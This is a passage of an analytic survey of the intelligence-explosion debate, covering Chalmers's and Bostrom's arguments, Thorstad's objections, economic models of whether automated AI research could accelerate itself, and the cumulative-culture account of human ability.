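It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument could succeed even if takeoff were much slower than any Bostrom calls moderate.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers who do have foresight should manage it too. Both arguments assume that intelligent behaviour depends on nothing that engineers cannot reproduce. (Chalmers puts consciousness aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone.)

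The second premise assumes that people will reach human-level AI by a method they can improve, or by one that soon leads them to such a method. This may not hold for every method. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Perfecting a brain emulation would make it more faithful to the brain, but not more intelligent. Machine learning is more promising because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and train the system for longer.

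The third premise rests on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the best machine it can design is at least 10 percent better than the best its designer could. Good left out this assumption about returns, which rules out the series that stops short of 120. If AI++ requires a hundredfold increase in intelligence, gains of 10 percent have to continue for 49 generations.

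The argument does not require gains in intelligence to continue forever or to occur in every kind of machine. Chalmers notes that the proportionality thesis needs to hold only for one suitable class of systems, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. The objection that no process can improve without limit therefore applies only if the limit comes within those generations.

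Proportionality by itself yields only exponential growth, because a gain of 10 percent per generation is a constant growth rate if all generations take equally long. To get faster growth, Chalmers adds the "speed explosion", Solomonoff's loop of faster computers and faster designers. If each successor is also 10 percent more intelligent, intelligence and speed pass every finite level by the same date. The speed-up shortens each successive generation and the proportionality thesis keeps the gains from dying away, but either effect could occur without the other.

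Many people doubt that there is a single quantity called intelligence, but Chalmers shows that the argument does not require one. It requires a capacity G that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with G. It also requires a capacity H that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough, so that if G explodes, H does too. For example, G could be programming ability and H the ability to solve scientific problems. This link between G and H is an added assumption, and it may hold for some capacities but not others. An explosion in programming ability might greatly improve mathematical ability without making systems much wiser.

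### What counts as a defeater

In a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci criticized a talk in which Chalmers presented the argument. He complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, and he took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way. On that reading the argument would be close to empty, since its conclusion would be that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it.

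The published paper uses "defeater" more narrowly, to mean something that prevents intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a war that destroys the chip factories. If each machine lacked the ability to design a better one, the proportionality thesis would be false, and the argument would fail despite its qualification about defeaters. Pigliucci's complaint about definitions is stronger. The paper defines the three levels by comparison with humans and mice, which leaves open what the comparison measures, although the version with G and H depends less on the answer.

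Chalmers sorts defeaters into situational ones, such as disasters and resource shortages, and motivational ones, in which humans or machines choose not to continue. He considers the motivational ones more likely. Governments might prevent the research, or an AI+ might conclude, like Good's selfish machine, that creating a successor was against its interests. Chalmers points out that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create better machines would be enough to keep the process going only if it came first, because other AI+ systems might otherwise keep it in check.

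In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on the argument. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that the argument stipulates a minimum gain per generation, which rules out such a series. This is correct, but as Chalmers acknowledges, it leaves open whether the stipulation will hold in practice. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis itself.

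Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter. Human IQ scores rise by about three points per decade, cultures also develop, and Hanson thought these processes would lead to AI++ on their own. Chalmers answered that three points per decade add up to 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ but nowhere near AI++. Cultural development is more powerful, but by Hanson's own estimate it took about 100,000 years to produce an increase as large as the one from mouse to human. The classical argument is therefore distinctive for its timing. Both sides can agree that intelligence will eventually grow enormously, but under the third premise it will do so within decades of AI+.

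### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the missing assumption as a question about investment. A system uses cognitive work to build a better system, which can then do more or better cognitive work. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on the returns to this reinvestment. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its return curves formally and say which curves historical evidence has already ruled out. For example, anyone who expects steeply diminishing returns should have a curve that also fits the evolution of human brains, Moore's Law and the progress of chess programs.

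The proposal makes the dispute easier to settle, but it assumes that past returns are informative about a feedback loop that did not exist in the past. Natural selection did not become more effective as brains grew, and chip engineers did not think faster as their chips sped up. The historical record therefore shows what a roughly constant design process achieved, and the effect of feeding improvements back into that process has to be estimated with a model.

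Brain size, speed and population are separate forms of investment, and their returns could differ. Yudkowsky takes the growth of hominid brains as evidence that additional brain tissue brought increasing returns in evolutionary fitness, presumably because the brain's "wiring algorithms" were improving. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so selection should enlarge a brain only while the added fitness outweighs the energy used. This inference is more careful than the popular argument, which notes that human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and concludes that modest increases in size produce enormous increases in ability. The growth of hominid brains does not directly show how intelligence scales with size. If the same logic applies to AI, better algorithms would make additional hardware more valuable. The inference assumes that the fitness gains came from general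 problem-solving ability, which could be wrong.

The returns to speed are the simplest to work out. A mind that runs ten times as fast does ten months of thinking in one month, and seeing this requires no theory of intelligence. The argument assumes that thinking is what limits progress. If the mind spends most of its time waiting for experiments or training runs, running it faster changes little.

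Returns on population depend on how much an extra copy of a researcher contributes. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, assume by default that research effort rises in proportion to effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more hardware. In an online discussion of their draft, a commenter objected that AI copies are identical, whereas each new human researcher brings different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied with a thought experiment about copying a talented engineer called Ava. The copies would start out identical, but they could retrain and have new ideas. A company that hired more people instead would draw on a limited pool of talent, so later recruits would on average be worse than Ava. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but thought a firm staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" in which everyone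 shared her blind spots.

Both may be right, at different scales. If new ideas do not become too hard to find, a duplication parameter λ somewhat below 1 is enough for an explosion, so strict proportionality is not required. But if the thousandth copy added almost nothing, the argument from population would fail, and the classical argument would have to rely on better or faster minds.

### Bostrom's formula

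Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put the dispute into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The formula is hard to dispute as a definition, so the argument's assumptions are about how the two quantities change.

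Suppose that the machine does the design work itself and that its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, the rate of change of intelligence is proportional to I, and growth is exponential. Bostrom's explosive model assumes instead that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Dividing optimisation power by recalcitrance then gives a rate proportional to I², and growth is hyperbolic.

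Thorstad counts five reasons in Bostrom's book for expecting low recalcitrance, meaning that improvement becomes easier as the machine gets better. Three are plausible but modest: engineers could streamline the first brain emulation, give a system more to read, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that all of this may happen but denies that it would be enough. For example, a machine that had absorbed the entire Library of Congress would know what humanity already knows collectively, and that knowledge has advanced humanity only to a limited extent. The other two reasons are that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, and that a system might cross a threshold at which its general reasoning takes over its own improvement. Thorstad thinks these two merely restate the hope they are supposed to support.

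Bostrom appeals to history to support the specific form 1/I for recalcitrance. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, as Moore's Law and software progress might suggest, then each additional unit of capacity takes less effort as capacity grows. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant. The semiconductor industry had to increase its research effort about 18-fold to keep Moore's Law going between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad therefore concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. Transistor counts are also not a measure of intelligence.

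The first objection alone does not establish this. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rise about 3-million-fold in 43 years. If effort rose 18-fold over the same period, the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 160,000. If transistors stood in for intelligence (I), recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense would have fallen roughly as I^−0.8, and a self-improving machine would still grow hyperbolically, at a rate proportional to about I^1.8. Each doubling did get harder. Economists usually measure difficulty per percentage gain and Bostrom measures it per unit, so difficulty can rise by the economists' measure while falling by Bostrom's.

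The second objection therefore matters much more. If each doubling of the transistor count adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, then intelligence rose by the same amount every year while effort rose 18-fold. Recalcitrance would then also have risen 18-fold, and Bostrom's model would not even produce exponential growth. Whether this history supports or undermines the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on how intelligence relates to hardware.

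*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) gives a different argument against the assumption of low recalcitrance. To pursue goals effectively, an agent has to predict its environment. Benthall models prediction as Bayesian reasoning, in which the agent gives each hypothesis a prior probability and updates these probabilities as data come in. Rewriting its own code may let the agent do this more efficiently, but it cannot supply new observations, and the computation still needs hardware. If data and hardware limit prediction, the recalcitrance of prediction stays high however clever the programmer is, which limits how far intelligence as a whole can improve. Benthall concludes that policy should focus on access to data and storage.

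This is a good argument against an intelligence explosion in a program that can only edit itself. It is weaker against a system that can buy computers, run experiments or generate its own training data. Chess and Go programs, for example, have learned by playing against themselves, because the rules determine who won. That method isn't available in biology or politics, which have no such rules. Benthall's argument doesn't refute Good's step 4, since the machine may still be able to design a better one, but it gives a reason to doubt the speed assumed in step 6.

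### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that AI could approach the human level, but disputes the claim that growth will stay fast through several orders of magnitude. Such growth has a low prior probability, so Thorstad demands correspondingly strong evidence for it. How low the probability is depends on the version of the claim. Predicting a leap as large as the one from mouse to human within months requires much better evidence than predicting a few years of unusually fast progress.

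Evidence from many fields supports the objection that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy catches go first. A billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their agricultural research spending by over 60 percent while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad concedes that AI systems doing research would escape one cause of the decline, the burden of mastering an ever larger stock of knowledge. But the easy discoveries would still run out, because that depends on the problem rather than on who is researching it.

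This refutes any assumption that research stays equally easy, but an explosion depends on the returns ratio r being above 1, which is possible even while ideas get steadily harder to find. In the semiconductor case, about four doublings of research effort accompanied more than 21 doublings of transistor count, which would put r at around 5. The ratio looks far lower in drug research. Thorstad notes that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing research productivity, but argues that even a slow decline becomes large over many cycles. However, the research workforce also compounds in the growth equation, so the objection succeeds only if the difficulty compounds faster.

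Bottlenecks are a different problem. If a tenth of the work is a training process that AI cannot improve, for example, the whole runs at most ten times as fast. That would still transform the field, but it might not improve AI by orders of magnitude unless someone also found a way around the remaining tenth. Mines, power stations and chip factories also take time to build. Chalmers's third premise can still hold despite such bottlenecks if "soon after" means decades, but they probably rule out a takeoff of days or weeks.

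Thorstad illustrates physical constraints with the expected end of Moore's Law. Denser circuits need more energy and risk overheating, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom. Chalmers had accepted in 2010 that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but thought it unlikely that evolution had stopped near the upper limit of possible intelligence. There should then be plenty of room above the human level, and Thorstad's objection does not show that the limit is close. Physical constraints therefore do not refute Chalmers's premises, although the resources needed to approach the limit could still make the process slow.

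Thorstad's last objection about growth is that intelligence increases much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially.

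However, Thompson and colleagues measured the chess and Go results in Elo points, and the results would be exponential if they had used the odds of winning. Thorstad fairly challenges defenders to propose a better measure, but the condition for AI research to accelerate itself is the same on either scale. The objection shows that hardware growth does not by itself imply an intelligence explosion, and it leaves the proportionality thesis unproved.

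### How much support the premises have

The weakest part of the classical case may be the positive evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers's main illustration is that the supposedly small difference between Alan Turing and an average human led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the same relation would hold over dozens of generations. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

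Chalmers could use design ability instead of intelligence as the self-amplifying capacity. But the example would then have to show that a slightly better designer produces a much better designer, and it is doubtful that Turing's machines could design anything. Thorstad's criticism of the example succeeds. The thesis could still be true, but supporting it would require other reasons.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson wrote their paper as a reply to recent philosophical critics of the singularity hypothesis, and it meets objections of Thorstad's kind in two ways. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version has much better arguments behind it while being nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend strong growth assumptions with data from machine learning and a mathematical model. One of the estimates they cite for r has a 90 percent interval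 from 0.82 to 2.42, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. (A reader of the draft noticed that it gave the lower end as 0.082.)

The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk on the same criticism, similarly calls the most extreme takeoff scenarios highly improbable. But it says it is credible that recursive self-improvement could, within a short time, change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad could accept this, since *Against the singularity hypothesis* allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". It also sets aside weaker economic claims, which it says deserve serious consideration.

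A period of very fast progress is therefore compatible with most of what Thorstad argues. The strong version still needs high returns to last through many generations, and no argument from the nature of intelligence has shown that they will.

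## Whether automated AI research could sustain its own acceleration

Intelligence is hard to measure, so recent models of takeoff leave it out. They describe how fast AI software improves, how much research that improvement takes, and what would change if AI systems did the research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) apply this approach to a *software intelligence explosion*, one driven by better algorithms alone, with the amount of hardware fixed. They ask whether progress would speed up once AI could do all the work of software research.

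Automated AI research could sustain its own acceleration if the returns ratio r is above 1. Here r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles once, so estimating it requires the historical growth rates of both. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed for a given accuracy has halved about every nine months. If total research effort had doubled every eighteen months, r would be 2. Eth and Davidson estimate that r is between 1 and 4, which favours an explosion.

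Other estimates are less one-sided. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares several of them. Erdil and colleagues got 0.83 from the history of computer chess. For computer vision, Davidson and Houlden got 1.2 and Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, got 1.26, but both ranges extend well below 1. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models is higher, at 1.89 (range 1.07 to 3.21). Together, these estimates make it hard to either rule out an explosion or count on one.

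Any estimate based on history may also overstate researchers' contribution, because hardware grew enormously over the same years and bigger computers may have made some of the progress possible. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by retraining older language model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Only the remaining factor of 2.6 would have appeared at any scale.

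Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this, in which algorithms help only as far as there is enough training hardware to exploit them. Suppose capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. With compute fixed at 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but further efficiency gains have no effect. They also offer a more hopeful reading, in which researchers may have found algorithms that suit ever larger computers because they expected to have them, and would have looked for something else if hardware had been fixed. Nobody can tell from the historical record which reading is right, because the hardware never stopped growing.

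### Experiments that need hardware

Researchers also use hardware to test their ideas. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments, or they might plan their experiments so well that they needed fewer of them. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to measure how readily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to computing, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of computing to labour by σ percent. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

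Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build this into the idea-production equation. In place of research labour they put a research effort F, which combines research computing K with labour L:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ gives the importance of computing. (If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).) Suppose that the weights are equal, that K, L and F all start at 1, and that only labour increases.

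| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times as much | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

If σ is below 1, no amount of AI labour can push research effort past a ceiling. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since a fixed staff of humans could then have produced an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed a higher threshold, 1/(1−γ), which is 2 when the weights are equal.

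To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, or from a company's founding if that was later. They compared the ratio of computing to staff with the ratio of wages to the rental price of computing. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the laboratories shifted their spending towards it, as expected if computing and staff are substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

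Whitfill and Wu then measured the hardware input as the number of experiments that a laboratory could run at close to the scale of its leading model, because a realistic test of a new idea needs more computing as the leading models grow. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the laboratories spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers and experiments are complements. With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

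The data are too weak to decide between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would be unaffected. If it changed over time, both could be wrong, and the near-zero one badly so, because the assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant. The assumption also puts training computing on both sides of the regression. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's 2024 research and development computing went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The estimate of 2.58 is also questionable, because if raw computing were the right measure, controlling for the size of the training runs should not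 have changed the result, but it reversed it.

Whether automated AI research could sustain its own acceleration depends heavily on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If results at a thousandth of full scale carry over reliably, the same hardware supports a thousand times as many useful tests. Human researchers already rely on this, and a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. But automated researchers that kept getting better at extrapolating could run more and more useful experiments without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest settling the matter by experiment, for example by giving teams random amounts of labour and computing, or more cheaply by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

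### Research tasks that AI cannot do

Tadepalli's more basic objection is that these models add up research labour as if it were all the same. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, which seems reasonable.

The alternative model splits AI research into many tasks and tracks two quantities. *Capability*, written α, is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much output AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency, so if an AI can already write code, a large gain in the quality of its code leaves capability unchanged. Efficiency multiplied by the hardware available for running AI researchers gives the supply of AI labour, measured in equivalent human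 researchers.

The tasks are complements, so plenty of output on one cannot fully make up for a shortage on another. Human researchers move to the tasks that AI can't do, and research can then go no faster than those tasks allow. Even with unlimited AI labour, a human staff of size L can reach a research capacity of at most

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli's baseline is 0.61, which makes the exponent 2.56. The table applies the model's full formula with that value, and gives research capacity as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone.

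| Tasks automated | AI labour 10 times the human staff | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 210 | 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 960 | 134,000 |

If half the tasks are automated, raising AI labour from 10 times the human staff to 1,000 times increases research capacity by only about a third. If AI labour is 10 times the staff, automating 99 percent of the tasks is no better than automating 90 percent, because there is too little AI labour for the automated tasks.

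Moving everyone to the remaining half of the tasks only doubles the human effort on each. The rest of the gain, up to the limit of about 6, comes from substitution, as abundant work on the automated tasks partly compensates for scarce work on the others. If no substitution were possible, the ceilings would be 2 and 10 instead of 6 and 370, and 10 is the usual limit for a process when one tenth of it can't be sped up. At σ = 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, they would be about 59 and 760,000. No one has measured σ for AI research, so although the model implies a ceiling, its height is largely a guess. The value of 0.61 comes from a model of automation by the research group Epoch AI, and Tadepalli supports it with other models based on how capital and labour substitute for each other in the wider economy.

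As AI improves, both quantities improve with it, and whether progress accelerates depends on how fast each does so. Tadepalli defines a return for each:

- the efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once;
- the capability returns are the number of times the ceiling on research capacity doubles over the same period.

A software intelligence explosion requires both to be above 1, and in the long run the lower of the two sets the pace. If efficiency improves quickly but capability does not, the tasks still done by humans come to dominate the cost of research and slow it down, which economists call the Baumol effect. If capability improves but efficiency does not, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread more thinly as each newly automated task takes a share of it. The number of AI researchers then stays constant, which is not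 enough to keep up as ideas get harder to find.

### An explosion in 49 percent of simulations

Efficiency is the easier of the two to estimate. Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four published rates of progress and gets an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running AI models at a fixed score on a science test, because running costs determine how many AI researchers a laboratory can afford. Staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the efficiency improvement by the logarithm of staff growth gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

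This figure depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. Using only the running-cost estimate would have given 1.36, while using only Gundlach and colleagues' 2.6-fold gain over eleven years, one of the four rates, would have given 0.1. In one version, Ho and Whitfill count the computing used for experiments as a research input, which makes inputs grow faster and lowers the baseline to 0.8.

Capability returns are harder to estimate, because there is no public list of the tasks in AI research and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer, the automated share depends on how much of all working time goes into long tasks. Tadepalli estimates from the 96 METR tasks with human completion times that each doubling of the horizon automates about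 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. Larger training runs produced 54 percent of the horizon growth, and that part would stop on fixed hardware. With it removed, the capability returns are 3.45.

That estimate is based on only the 15 tasks that were longer than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour would lower the capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero instead would have roughly the same effect, and making both changes would lower them to about 0.5. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with clear goals and automatic scoring, so AI may be able to do less of the actual work than its horizon implies.

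Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the literature.

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in 49 percent of the simulations, only capability did in 37 percent, only efficiency did in 7 percent, and neither did in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because it is only the share of draws from a set of input ranges. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its returns were lower than those of capability in 80 percent of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs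 would remove 24 percent.

The 49 percent also includes some very mild explosions. At returns of 1.07, with no duplication of effort between researchers, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would make progress only about 57 percent faster in the long run. The model still produces a singularity in this case, but only because it assumes that every gain feeds back immediately. It leaves out the generation time that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* emphasises.

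The largest omission is the hardware for experiments. Tadepalli's model includes computing only as a way to run AI researchers, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure cannot occur in it, and allowing for that bottleneck would lower the 49 percent. Correcting other omissions would raise it. The human share of research shrinks in the model but never reaches zero, so AI never does all the research. And if an AI became far better than any human at choosing what to work on, this would appear in the model only as greater efficiency on one task, whereas some forecasters expect such superhuman judgement to drive the whole process. Tadepalli also divides growth rates measured over different periods. The running costs cover April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff numbers start in late 2022.

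### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback loop in AI research is currently too weak to sustain itself. In their model, acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three numbers is more than 1: the returns to research, the research effort that extra capability adds, and the capability that extra efficiency adds. They set the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. The third is about 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15 percent. One point is the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

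Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped software engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, a little over half of what the condition requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

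Small changes to the inputs can reverse this result. One estimate they cite has algorithmic efficiency rising tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would double the returns to research and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent they observe. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19 percent per point, and they do believe the figure has been rising. In a note for METR, two of the nine authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

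Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he expects very fast progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, but calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures imply that it needs to be only about 1.8 times stronger. Much of the difference between these estimates could come from the fourfold productivity gain used in the lower one. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those numbers, the same calculation implies that the loop is 3.6 to 7.3 times too weak. Even this may overstate the loop's strength, because human work is only one of the inputs to research.

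Naam and Tadepalli appear to contradict each other because they measure the loop at different stages. Naam finds it several times too weak to sustain acceleration when AI does part of the research. Tadepalli finds it almost exactly at the threshold, using a condition that applies in the limit, once AI does nearly all of the research.

In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strength of the loop depends on the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Each point of capability adds research effort equal to that share multiplied by about 0.15 to 0.3. With the model's other inputs, the loop's strength is then between one and two times the share. If AI researchers account for a tenth of the spending, the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain acceleration, which is Naam's range. If they account for nearly all of it, the strength is between about 1 and 2,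 which includes Tadepalli's 1.07. No laboratory has published the real share, though OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

AI labour's share of the research budget cannot approach 100 percent if experiments continue to absorb much of the money. If half the budget went to experiments, the strength of the loop would be between about 0.5 and 1, too low for an explosion even with no human researchers left. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI labour and experiments are substitutes or complements, a question Whitfill and Wu left unanswered. As AI labour gets cheaper, its share will rise and strengthen the loop if the two are substitutes, but fall and weaken the loop if they are complements.

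Naam's estimate has prompted a wider debate but apparently no direct rebuttal. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes Naam's other reasons for doubt: AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, each gain in capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration in September, although METR's November assessment of Anthropic reported one. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also cites, agree that progress has sped up but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last.

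*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) comes closest to a reply. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks automated research would then make so much progress in a single year that AI would equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went very quickly from failing at arithmetic to solving famous problems. In both, a system can check its answers, practise thousands of times, and combine persistence with ideas from neighbouring fields.

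The comparison is fair for some of the work. It is easy to check whether a piece of software runs faster, but finding out whether a new language model design is better at full scale may take a large training run, which no proof checker can replace. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking is easy, and cite an "apple-picking" model in which AI quickly takes the gains within its reach and then runs into diminishing returns. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert similarly predicts that adding more agents and computing to a problem will bring more loss and repetition. In the growth equation, the duplication parameter λ would fall as the AI workforce grew. Estimates of r from past data would then be too high, because they come from research staffs that roughly doubled each year, not ones that grew a thousandfold.

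Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only the abilities that contribute to it, as Chalmers's version of the argument allowed. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect rapid progress in software, games and mathematics, and slow progress in messier fields where good data are scarce and results are hard to check. But a narrow system could, for instance, discover algorithms that learn from very little data, and progress in the messier fields might then follow quickly.

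## How human abilities accumulated across many minds

The record of human abilities is much longer than the data on AI research, which go back a few decades at most. That history gives the distributed account its main example and its mechanism. People can do far more today than in the Stone Age, although the individual brain has changed little. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) separates intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using tools and other artefacts. Most of the growth has been in techne, and many anthropologists attribute it to *cumulative culture*, knowledge that people pass on and improve until no individual could have invented it alone.

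### The ratchet and the collective brain

Suppose a girl accurately copies her aunt's fish trap, then narrows the entrance so that fewer fish escape. The next learner starts from the better trap. If people copied carelessly, the improvement would be lost, and every generation would reinvent much the same trap. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues call this accumulation of improvements a ratchet, after the device that lets a wheel turn forwards but not back. *Eureka!*, an article on the psychology of innovation, notes that technological innovations in particular often come from collective, incremental efforts over a long time.

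The girl doesn't need to know why a narrow entrance works. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, experiments show that solutions can keep improving through selective copying even when nobody understands why they work. The paper attributes large leaps mostly to luck and to recombination, in which people join existing ideas into a new one. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues give an example from the Khanty of Siberia in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. The Khanty's traditional sledges could not take the strain when people began pulling them with snowmobiles. One innovator borrowed features from Russian horse-drawn sledges, and the hybrid spread from community to community.

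Recombination makes a large stock of techniques more valuable. Ten techniques form 45 possible pairs, and twenty form 190. Most pairs are useless, but the number of pairs grows faster than the number of techniques. In the model from *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, small changes in population size therefore have disproportionate effects on how many cultural traits a population holds.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna call a society that innovates in this way a "collective brain". A new idea doesn't depend on any particular innovator, much as a thought doesn't depend on any particular neuron. How well a collective brain works depends on how much contact people have, how accurately they copy one another, and how much their ideas differ.

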